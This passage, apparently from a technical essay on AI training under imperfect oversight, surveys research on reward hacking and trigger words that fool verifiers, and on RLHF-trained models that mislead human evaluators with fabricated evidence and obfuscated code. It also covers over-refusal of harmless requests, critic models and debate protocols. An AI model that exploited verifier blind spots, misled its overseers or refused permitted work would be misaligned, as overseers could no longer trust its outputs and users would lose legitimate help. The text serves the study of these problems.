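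The same blind spot can be harmless to a different model. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned about as well as with a perfect verifier. When answers containing "python" had only a 50% chance of getting past the verifier, the models stopped exploiting the word and almost reached the ideal result.

Occasionally using a perfect verifier helped less than one might hope. When it was used in one step out of ten, progress was delayed instead of plateauing, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it in half of the steps. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

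### Test suites with natural gaps

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, and real blind spots may be harder to exploit. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* using MBPP, the short Python problems mentioned earlier. Each problem has about three tests, and an extended version adds about 105 more. Zhang trained one group of models on the original tests and another on the additional ones, with the same 250 problems and starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Each group had five runs of 400 steps.

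The original tests produced a training reward 8.37 points higher. Zhang then used the additional tests to score the models on new problems, where those trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points behind, with an upper limit of 0.75 points. So the weak tests made training look more successful than it was without measurably harming the models.

They did reward bad programs, since about half of the rewarded programs that failed the additional tests were actually wrong. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the additional tests, so all the reward went to doubtful programs.

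But the model did not learn to produce more wrong programs that pass. Programs that failed the additional tests made up 14.5% of the rewarded ones in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang found the same kinds of wrong output in samples from untrained models, and saw no growth when training two other models for 800 steps. These misses are persistent, because a given wrong program passes every time, but there seems to be no trick that works across problems. A wrong program that passes three tests on sorting probably won't help with a problem about dates, whereas "Certainly" worked for every sum.

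The result may not hold for stronger models or longer tasks. Training improved scores on new problems by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so the weak tests had little improvement to undo.

### When the overseers are people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration that models can also learn to produce failures that people miss. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's judgements, then train the policy to score well on it. Wen and colleagues did this for questions about long passages, once with a reward model based on judgements of similar answers and once with one based on general preferences between chatbots. For programming problems, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators tended to check programs with a few simple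 tests.

They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. The evaluators had three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Accuracy barely changed, but approval rose, and people accepted far more of the wrong outputs:

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
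| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

On programming, the evaluators' recall therefore fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the drop.

The trained models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests. These programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs written before training typically failed the first one. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong outputs misled people much less often, which suggests that errors in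 the original reward caused the misleading outputs.

Wen and colleagues' programming experiment and Zhang's both used a handful of simple tests, but only Wen and colleagues found that wrong programs became more likely to pass. Their model was larger, at 7B parameters, and its problems were harder, so it may have had more ways to write a plausible wrong program.

Later studies found similar effects when training rewarded the impression an output made. According to *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating above 80%. On a marketplace benchmark, it also made all four measured kinds of misleading language much more common, including unverified claims and statements that are technically true but misleading. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for changing a receiver's belief.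 On one test set with stubborn receivers, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Models trained against stubborn receivers also used false information more often than those trained against neutral ones. An overseer who becomes harder to convince without getting better at checking may therefore encourage fabrication.

### Test whether the misses can spread

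These results are consistent with each other if what matters is whether the policy can find a failure that the overseer misses and reproduce it. Gupta and Joshi reach this conclusion in their survey. They describe several natural blind spots, including a language-model judge that accepted answers with a generic opening. After one model was trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs that the judge accepted.

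A developer can look for such misses before training by thoroughly checking some outputs that passed and having the overseer judge the failures among them again. If the overseer now flags these about as often as it flags other failures, the misses were probably random. If the same ones keep passing, the developer can look for a feature they share, such as an opening phrase or a made-up citation, and add it to failures that the overseer caught. If those failures then pass, the model could learn to use the feature. Egashira and colleagues' experiments suggest that the developer should also check how common the feature is in the model's outputs and whether outputs with it are worse than average.

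If nothing like this turns up and the overseer has a clearly positive *J*, rewarding passes is reasonable, especially when users will rely on the model's first answer. If there is a reproducible miss that the developer can't fix, ignoring passes is safer, though penalties on other outputs can still push probability towards a popular shortcut.

The choice can also differ between problems. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. These counts predicted where training would later reward missed failures (rank correlation 0.80). A developer could run a similar check, then ignore passes on the problems with the most missed failures and reward passes on the rest.

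There is only weak evidence for the compromise of giving every pass a small reward. Xu and colleagues also tested this, and average pass@16 was 50.7% for the 4B model and 48.8% for the 8B model, both between the GRPO and NOPO results. On single attempts at CodeContests, the 4B model scored 22.4%, worse than with either method and worse than before training. On the TACO programming problems, adding the small reward to the penalties raised the 4B model's pass@16 by only about 0.2 points.

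Rewarding only the passes that the verifier is most confident about may work better. In *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, Lin (2026) trained models that answer questions about images. For each question, a verifier scored four answers, and training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. On MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions, this lowered accuracy on new questions by 1.42 points on average across six combinations of model and verifier. When Lin kept only the pairs whose favoured answer had a high confidence score, accuracy rose by 0.98 points. In one combination, stricter selection raised the share of favoured answers that were correct from 52% to 87%.

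This works only if the verifier is more confident about correct answers than wrong ones. If a trigger makes the verifier confident about a wrong answer, strict selection would favour the outputs the developer needs to exclude. The gain was also small, partly because even training on correct preferences improved accuracy on new questions by only 0.80 points.

### Warning signs during training

The clearest warning is a pass rate that rises while accuracy on an independent check stays flat or falls. Lin's models improved by 3.52 points on the questions they trained on but got worse on new ones. The same method worked on the MathVista benchmark, where one of the models gained 9.6 points on its training questions and 8.0 on new ones. The developer therefore needs an independent check for each new task, even if the verifier has worked well on other tasks.

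A growing share of missed failures among the passes is more worrying than a gap between the pass rate and the independent check. Zhang's models had a large gap throughout, but that share hardly changed, so a gap alone doesn't prove that training is doing harm. In contrast, the verifier that accepted nearly correct sums was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. To track the share of missed failures, the developer can recheck a random sample of passes at regular intervals. With 100 passes each time, a rise from 20% to 40% would stand out, but a rise to 25% could easily be chance.

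Changes in the outputs can give an earlier warning. A phrase or format that spreads quickly through passing outputs is worth checking, as are outputs that become very short or harder to read. If nearly every attempt at hard problems suddenly passes, the model has probably found a way around the verifier.

A lack of successful cheating early on doesn't guarantee that it won't happen later. Gupta and Joshi describe models that could modify their own evaluator. The models' early attempts to cheat failed and became less common, but later attempts succeeded. Reading a few outputs by hand isn't enough either, because wrong outputs may convince the developer, as they convinced Wen and colleagues' evaluators. The people who recheck outputs that passed need more time or better tools than the overseer had, and they shouldn't know which version of the model produced each output.

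## Keep the model from retreating into refusals

Overseers don't usually flag refusals, so a model that learns mainly from flags can get fewer of them by answering less. **Over-refusal** means declining requests the model could have answered safely. Chat assistants are the best-documented case, because much of their safety training has taught them what not to say.

### Assistants that learned what to avoid

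*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early Anthropic assistant whose RLHF reward model was trained on two sets of human judgements. For both sets, crowdworkers talked with a model that offered two replies at each turn. Workers collecting helpfulness data picked the better reply, while those collecting harm data tried to elicit harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.

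Many of the resulting assistants were evasive. They gave the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, for example recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough. The assistants' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the crowdworkers' data, while their helpfulness scores were ordinary.

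Their explanation is that refusing is easy to learn. To score well on a provocative prompt, a model only has to recognize that the request is harmful and reply "I can't answer that." A better reply would explain what is wrong with the request and perhaps talk the user out of it, which they called "hostage negotiation". But because the workers kept choosing the worse reply, the later turns of these conversations contained no sophisticated good replies to learn from. They wrote that the data "only tells models what *not* to do". The reply the workers passed over counted as better, but only because it was the less harmful of the two.

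They partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. That gave the model more practice at being useful, but it still had no examples of a good reply to a harmful request. For future work, they planned to have crowdworkers choose the best reply instead. The workers would need clearer instructions, because in early trials some were confused when asked to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful reply.

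Later that year, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, tried to train an assistant that would decline harmful requests without being evasive. They noted that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to such requests. They replaced human judgements of harm with those of a model guided by about ten written principles.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful prompt, criticizes its answer and rewrites it. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi. The first answer recommends an app, and the revision says that hacking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. Training on the revisions shows the model what to say instead. In the second stage, a model uses the principles to compare pairs of replies, and these comparisons, together with human judgements of helpfulness, determine the reward.

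The new assistants were less harmful than the earlier ones at the same level of helpfulness. However, the evaluators were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, so the harmlessness scores partly measured whether the replies engaged with the request. An overseer who could only flag harm would have had no reason to prefer either reply.

### How refusals spread to harmless requests

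Over-refusal can also come from the way a model generalizes. Training a model to refuse questions about killing animals can make it refuse ordinary programming questions that resemble them, such as "How to kill a python process". In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why this happens.

A training step changes parameters that the model uses for every prompt. Suppose the step makes a refusal more likely for a harmful prompt *x*. For another prompt *x*′, the change is roughly proportional to the similarity of the two prompts' gradients, which measure how the model's output on each prompt depends on its parameters:

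Δ*P*(refusal | *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*)

Lu and colleagues trained three small models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The models learned to resist most harmful prompts, but also refused more than 20% of harmless ones that looked harmful. The similarity *K* between these two kinds of prompt was high from the start and barely changed during training, so learning to refuse the harmful prompts kept making the models more likely to refuse the harmless ones. The probability of refusing even ordinary prompts reached about 10% early in training.

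Their remedy is to train the model to tell the two kinds of prompt apart before teaching it to refuse. They trained it to separate its internal representations of 250 harmless look-alikes from those of 500 harmful prompts, then did the usual safety training. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, this raised the share that Qwen2.5-7B answered from 34% to 71%. Its safety score fell only from 95% to 94%. Simply adding the look-alikes, with helpful answers, to the safety training raised the share to 53%.

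*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examines why correct examples are not enough. In the model studied, gradients from harmful prompts pointed in similar directions and so reinforced one another. They were also more similar to the gradient for refusing a look-alike than to the gradient for answering it. Training on harmful prompts can therefore make the model more likely to refuse a look-alike, even when the data pairs that look-alike with a helpful answer.

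In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the wording that models learn to associate with refusal. They took harmful requests from the training data and removed the harmful intent, keeping everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal an office's confidential papers became a request to retrieve documents "legally and securely". They then reworded each harmless request three times, moving further from the original each time. The table shows how often an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused.

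| Harmless request | Before safety training | Trained only on refusals | Trained with 20% of the weight on refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Close rewording | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| Looser rewording | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Loosest rewording | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

Refusals became less common as the wording moved away from the harmful original, as one would expect if the model had learned to react to harmless parts of the request. In the last column, the other 80% of the weight was on ordinary questions with helpful answers. These examples reduced the problem but left it severe, probably because they had little in common with the harmful requests.

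Xue and colleagues therefore replaced about 22,000 ordinary examples with 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful ones, each paired with a helpful answer. This cut the model's refusals from 95.8% to 1.0% on a set of school mathematics problems and from 99.9% to 59.2% on the hardest OR-Bench prompts. The model also became somewhat less safe, as the success rate of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 1.4% to 8.0%.

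The wording of the refusals in the training data also affects how often a model refuses harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the replies in a safety dataset into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of the danger. Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of one set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones after training on both parts, and 71% after training on the explanations alone. When each explanation also named the specific action that was dangerous, the model answered 80%. On two sets of harmful prompts, it complied with 2% after training on both parts, and with 4% and 5% after training on the specific explanations.

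All four studies trained models on examples of refusals. They explain how a refusal spreads once a model has learned it, but they don't measure how often negative-only training produces refusals. The practical lesson for developers who train on refusals is to include harmless requests that closely match the harmful ones.

### Over-refusal in current models

Refusing more does not reliably make a model safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, mostly small ones from earlier generations. On OR-Bench, they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless prompts, and this rate had almost no correlation with how often they complied with harmful ones (*r* = −0.03). The model that refused most still complied with 11.7% of the harmful prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B refused only 0.8% of the harmless prompts and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones.

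Among leading models, over-refusal now depends heavily on the subject. Anthropic reported very low rates for Claude Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But Fable 5 also has separate classifiers that look for dangerous requests, which the system can hand to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this handoff on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

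Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August 2026. *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how the company consulted experts, rewrote the rules to specify harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new data. The change cut the number of biology questions handed to the older model by 85% in Anthropic's own tests, according to a Chinese news report by IT之家, *Anthropic优化Claude Fable 5模型生物安全机制，减少85%误拦截* (2026). Fable 5 still restricted requests for specialist biology research and drug development.

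Anthropic's later Fable 5.1 is more capable at cybersecurity, so the company chose a wider safety margin and expected to keep blocking some harmless uses. Anthropic said the model's safeguards blocked fewer harmless uses than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. The same trade-off can appear in a model's own refusals. On cybersecurity tests in its coding tool, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

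### Multiply helpfulness by safety

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward changed so that a refusal no longer earns as much as a useful answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, called safe-completion training. This training bases the reward on the model's reply, whereas earlier models learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer it fully or refuse.

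The difference matters most for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. In one example, a user asks what battery, wiring and current are needed to ignite a pyrotechnic material from 25 metres away. OpenAI's o3, trained with the older method, answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when the wording was slightly more suspicious. GPT-5 withheld the specifications even when the request read like an engineering exercise, but it pointed the user to fire-safety standards and offered to draft a checklist of questions for the manufacturer.

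Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer to a harmless request, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second, reinforcement learning gives each reply the reward

*r* = *h* × *s*

where *s* measures safety and *h* measures helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. A reply that complies fully with the safety policy gets an *s* of 1, a severe violation gets 0, and a minor violation gets something in between. A reply can earn a high *h* by doing what the user asked, or by explaining clearly why it can't and suggesting something useful instead.

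Here are three replies to a dual-use request, with scores chosen for illustration:

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Partial answer without dangerous details | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Full answer with dangerous details | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the reward depended only on flags, the bare refusal and the partial answer would both get 1, so training would not favor the partial answer. Multiplying *h* and *s* also works better than adding them, because with *h* + *s* the dangerous answer would get 1.0, nearly as much as the refusal's 1.1.

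The formula still depends on the safety judge's recall. If the judge misses the dangerous details, the full answer earns 1, compared with 0.6 for the partial answer. The two would have tied under a reward based only on flags, so adding helpfulness makes the full answer more attractive when the judge misses the danger. If the misses are random and recall is *R*, the full answer earns 1 − *R* on average, so the partial answer earns more only when recall is above 40%.

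Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. Each version answered about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic four times. More than half of the prompts concerned illegal or harmful activities. A language model graded every reply as safe or unsafe, then scored the safe ones for helpfulness. A bare refusal scored 1, safety advice 2, a partial answer or a concrete alternative 3, and a full answer 4.

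The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. It was slightly more helpful on dual-use and harmless prompts, and its helpfulness score was more than a full point higher on malicious ones. Much of the gain on malicious prompts may come from better refusals, since adding safety advice to a bare refusal is enough to raise its score from 1 to 2. The helpfulness averages also leave out unsafe replies, so they cover somewhat different replies for each version.

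When the safe-completion version gave an unsafe reply, the reply was usually less harmful than the other version's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it was as safe as the other version and about half a point more helpful. Yuan and colleagues also compared o3 with GPT-5, although these models differ in much more than their safety training. Among unsafe replies to the biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's and 14.7% of GPT-5's carried a moderate or high risk of harm.

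Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion version's replies safe, and 87% of the other version's. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other reply in 30%. This is good evidence that rewarding helpfulness can reduce refusals without making a chat assistant less safe.

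### Try answering some of the requests

Low helpfulness scores discourage refusals in general, but someone has to look at an answer to find out whether a particular request had a safe and useful one. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has only about a 15% chance of including an answer. If all 16 are refusals, the model can't learn from them that answering would have scored higher.

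Learning theorists call this problem **apple tasting**. A learner decides whether to taste or discard each apple in a series. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter. Users rarely check their spam folders, so the filter gets feedback on the spam it lets through but not on the real messages it hides.

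Helmbold and colleagues, who first studied the problem in 2000, showed how to adapt a learner designed for full feedback. Suppose that with full feedback it would taste at most *M*₊ rotten apples and discard at most *M*₋ good ones. Under apple tasting, it follows the same rule but tastes each apple it would have discarded with a small probability *p*. Over *T* apples, the extra tasting wastes at most *pT* tastes on rotten apples. Each error that makes it discard good apples comes to light after about 1/*p* of them. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

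*M*₊ + *pT* + *M*₋/*p*

The bound is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), which gives *M*₊ + 2√(*TM*₋). With 10,000 apples, an *M*₊ of 5 and an *M*₋ of 4, the learner should taste 2% of the apples it would otherwise discard. The bound is then 405 mistakes, compared with 9 under full feedback. If the learner never tasted those apples, a single error in its rule could make it discard good ones forever.

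The number of mistakes depends on whether good or bad apples are the exception. If only one of endless varieties is bad, the learner can taste everything until it meets the bad one, making just one mistake. If only one is good, a learner with full feedback can discard everything until it learns that it discarded the good one, which is also just one mistake. But under apple tasting, Raman and colleagues' results imply that the worst-case number of mistakes grows with √*T* for even the best learner. For 10,000 apples, that number is between about 12 and 201. A model that starts by refusing everything is in a similar position, because it has to find the acceptable requests without being told which refusals were wrong.

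Deliberate tasting also helps when no rule fits the labels perfectly. For that case, Raman and colleagues give an algorithm that weighs the predictions of *N* candidate rules but tastes each of *T* apples with a probability of at least √(ln *N* / (2*T*)). With 1,000 rules and 10,000 apples, that minimum is about 1.9%.

A learner may be able to choose which cases to try first, as a company does when it decides whom to interview. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) studies learners that can choose the order. This makes some problems much easier, with mistakes growing no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples. But when only one of infinitely many varieties is good, mistakes still grow roughly with the square root of the number of apples.

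A developer can do the equivalent of tasting during training, before any user sees the replies. For requests that the model nearly always refuses, the developer can sample answers from a model trained only to be helpful, as Bai and colleagues did for *Constitutional AI*, and have the overseer check them. But the theory assumes that tasting reveals whether something is good, and an answer that passes a one-sided overseer's check may still be bad. Someone must therefore be able to recognize a good answer before trying more answers can show that a refusal was a mistake.

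### Helpfulness needs a judge

In chat, someone can often recognize a successful reply. A user who asked for a polite letter to a landlord can see whether they got one, and a grader can tell whether a safety checklist addresses the question. Training can therefore reward a useful reply over a refusal. On a hard scientific problem, the grader may be unable to tell a correct solution from a plausible wrong one, so the helpfulness score would reward both.

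Suppose a model can either attempt a proof or admit that it has none. An attempt that passes earns 1, a flagged attempt earns 0, and an admission earns 0.3 for being honest and safe. The overseer never flags a correct proof and catches a random share *R* of the wrong ones. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, an attempt earns on average

1 − *R*(1 − *c*)

If the grader is the language model that caught 12.5% of the wrong olympiad solutions, an attempt earns 0.875 on average even when the model being trained has no chance of being right, so training would teach it to bluff every time.

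The developer could increase the reward for admitting failure. If that reward is 0.9, the model should attempt a proof only when it has more than a 20% chance of being right. This threshold is very sensitive to the overseer's recall, which was estimated at between 10.6% and 15.5% from the 100 expert checks described earlier. If recall is 10.6%, the model would attempt any proof with more than about a 6% chance of being right, but if recall is 15.5%, it would give up on problems it could solve one time in three.

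## Help the overseer find more failures

A model has less to gain from bluffing when the overseer catches more of its wrong answers. One way to raise the overseer's recall is to add a **critic**, a person or model that points out flaws in an output. The overseer doesn't have to trust the critic, because it can check each flaw the critic names, and this can be much less work than searching the whole output. If the best available critic has searched hard and found no flaw that the overseer can confirm, a pass is better evidence that the output is good.

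### What has to go right

The critic has to name a real flaw in an output that the overseer would otherwise have passed, and the overseer has to be able to confirm it. If the critic does this for a share *c* of the missed failures, and the overseer confirms a share *v* of those flaws, recall rises from *R* to

*R* + (1 − *R*)*cv*

The language model that caught 12.5% of the wrong olympiad solutions could catch more with a critic's help. If the critic found a flaw in 60% of the failures the model misses, and the model could confirm 80% of those flaws, recall would rise to about 55%, and the share of passed solutions that are wrong would fall from 46% to 31%. If the model couldn't follow the critic's objections at all, *v* would be zero and the critic wouldn't raise recall, however good it was.

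A critic can also invent flaws. If the overseer in this example believed the critic's invented flaws in 10% of the good solutions that used to pass, flag precision would fall from about 95% to 84%, and training would penalize many more good answers.

A flaw still needs confirming even when many critics agree on it. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the finding, endorsed a supposed vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL, but a single practical test showed that it did not exist.

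### Critique models

OpenAI researchers used models to criticize summaries (Saunders et al., 2022) and later model-written code (CriticGPT, 2024). *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that the critiques helped people find flaws in both, although the critics sometimes made up problems. Saunders et al. also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticize. Whether critics keep up therefore depends on which effect grows faster.

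Many studies report how many flaws a critic finds but not how often it objects to good work. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured both. A small Anthropic model wrote short Python programs, and other models reviewed the ones that passed the visible tests. A hidden test suite showed that 110 of the reviewed programs were wrong and 150 were right. Recall here is therefore the share of failures that a reviewer caught among those the visible tests had missed.

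Reviewers labelled each finding as serious enough to block the program or as advisory. A program counted as flagged if any of several independent readings produced a blocking finding, except in the last row, which also counts advisory findings. The last column shows what flag precision would be if half of the programs were bad.

| Reviewer | Flag recall | Good programs flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|
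| GPT-5.6 Terra, 8 readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra, 4 readings | 32.7% | 10.7% | 75% |
| Three model families, 20 readings in all | 48.2% | 36.0% | 57% |
| Stronger Anthropic model, 8 readings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 52% |
| The same Anthropic model, any finding counts | 59.1% | 34.0% | 63% |

None of these reviewers has the high precision that one-sided oversight requires, so a developer shouldn't train on their objections until someone has confirmed them. More readings found more failures. With Terra, recall rose from 10.7% for one reading to 30.0% for eight, and the eighth still added almost two percentage points. But pooling three model families raised false flags by more than it raised recall.

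The last two rows describe the same reviews. The Anthropic model's reviews listed an issue in most of the bad programs but rarely rated it serious enough to block them. A recall figure therefore means little without the rule for counting flags and the corresponding false-flag rate.

Some failures may be impossible for any critic to find. The first three model families never flagged 57 of the 110 wrong programs. Two model raters judged that in 44 of those cases the specification didn't settle what the program should do, so a reviewer with only the specification couldn't know which result the hidden tests expected.

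The critic's instructions also matter. Dong added one sentence telling the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover, which raised recall by 30.9 points but also raised false flags by 20.7. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often reject correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

A second review may find more failures if a different model does it. In Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 42.7% of planted errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than one by each model, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The evidence is also weak because some of the experiment's records were incomplete or of uncertain origin.

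### Reward critics for real flaws

Training can teach a critic to invent flaws if the reward depends only on its verdict. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. Experts had scored each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the model's reward depended on how close its score was to theirs. It could therefore earn the full reward by giving a bad proof a low score and citing a flaw that wasn't there.

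A second model was trained to check whether the flaws the critic named existed and justified its score, and the critic's reward was multiplied by the second model's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic's scores stayed as accurate. Because the critic was trained to get high ratings from this same model, the ratings may overstate the improvement.

Shao and colleagues then used the two models to label new proofs automatically. The critic examined each proof many times, and the second model checked the critic's objections. A proof got the low score of its harshest critiques if enough of them held up, and it counted as correct if no objection did. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labelling replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' in spot checks.

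This worked well for competition mathematics. The resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and the proofs that experts accepted as complete had passed all 64 attempts to find a flaw. But the labelling rule counts a proof as correct whenever no flaw is found. If both models systematically miss one kind of error, proofs with that error are labelled correct in the training data, and the next critic learns to accept them.

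### Debate

**Debate** turns criticism into a game that trains both sides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018. One common version has these steps:

1. A model, the proposer, answers a question.
2. A second model, the critic, argues that the answer is wrong.
3. The two may reply to each other for a fixed number of rounds.
4. A judge, who may know much less than either of them, reads the exchange and decides who won.
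5. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

In another version, the two models defend different answers and the judge picks one.

The exchange is meant to reduce a large question to one that the judge can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes one step, a call to a software library. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge then only has to check which version is installed.

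Debate relies on the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. A proposer giving a false answer has to defend every part of it, while the critic needs only one flaw that the judge can recognize. If this is right and the critic can find that flaw, proposers trained to win should learn to give true answers.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Sometimes both debaters know that an argument is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step. Researchers call this an **obfuscated argument**. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with an example from Barnes (2020), in which a dishonest debater claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find its factors efficiently.

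The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. Whichever range the opponent challenges, the debater divides it into ten smaller ranges and repeats the claim. If only one range in ten contains a factor each time, an opponent who guesses has a one in 1,000 chance of choosing a range that contains a factor in the third round.

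A judge could settle this dispute by running the quick test. A scientific argument or a long plan may have no such test, and a judge who waits for a confirmed flaw would let the false claim pass. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond with a protocol in which the prover's opponent never has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, makes a claim and divides it into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, says how likely these are to be true, separately and in combination. Alice then picks one to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for a person to judge. At each stage, Alice earns more the further off Bob's probability is, but only if she correctly said whether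 it was too high or too low.

In the prime-number example, Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's ten claims is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one, which implies that her argument is wrong. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the claim she picks is probably true, and Bob's 90% estimate that it is true is off by only 0.1. If she obfuscates again, the next error is at most about 0.01. She gains very little, and Bob wins without finding a factor.

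Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low without using much more computation than she does. For an honest Alice to win, she must be able to answer every smaller claim that might come up, and her argument must be **stable**, meaning that small errors in the smaller claims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. Formally, if each smaller answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

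Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. The conclusion changes only if at least a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. For an argument with ten steps that must all be right, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the argument fails.

The protocol rejects a correct argument if every way of dividing it is unstable. The designers chose to allow these false flags because the protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one. Scientific conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence fit the stability assumption much better than long chains of reasoning do.

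The protocol could also be hard to use in training. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵍ, where *g* is the number of smaller claims at each stage. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the debate. With ρ at 4 and a depth of five, the reward is only 1/4,096, which might be too small to learn from. The theorem also treats the human's final judgement as the truth, so it doesn't protect against systematic errors in that judgement.

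A July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the original definition of stability.

### Experiments with model judges

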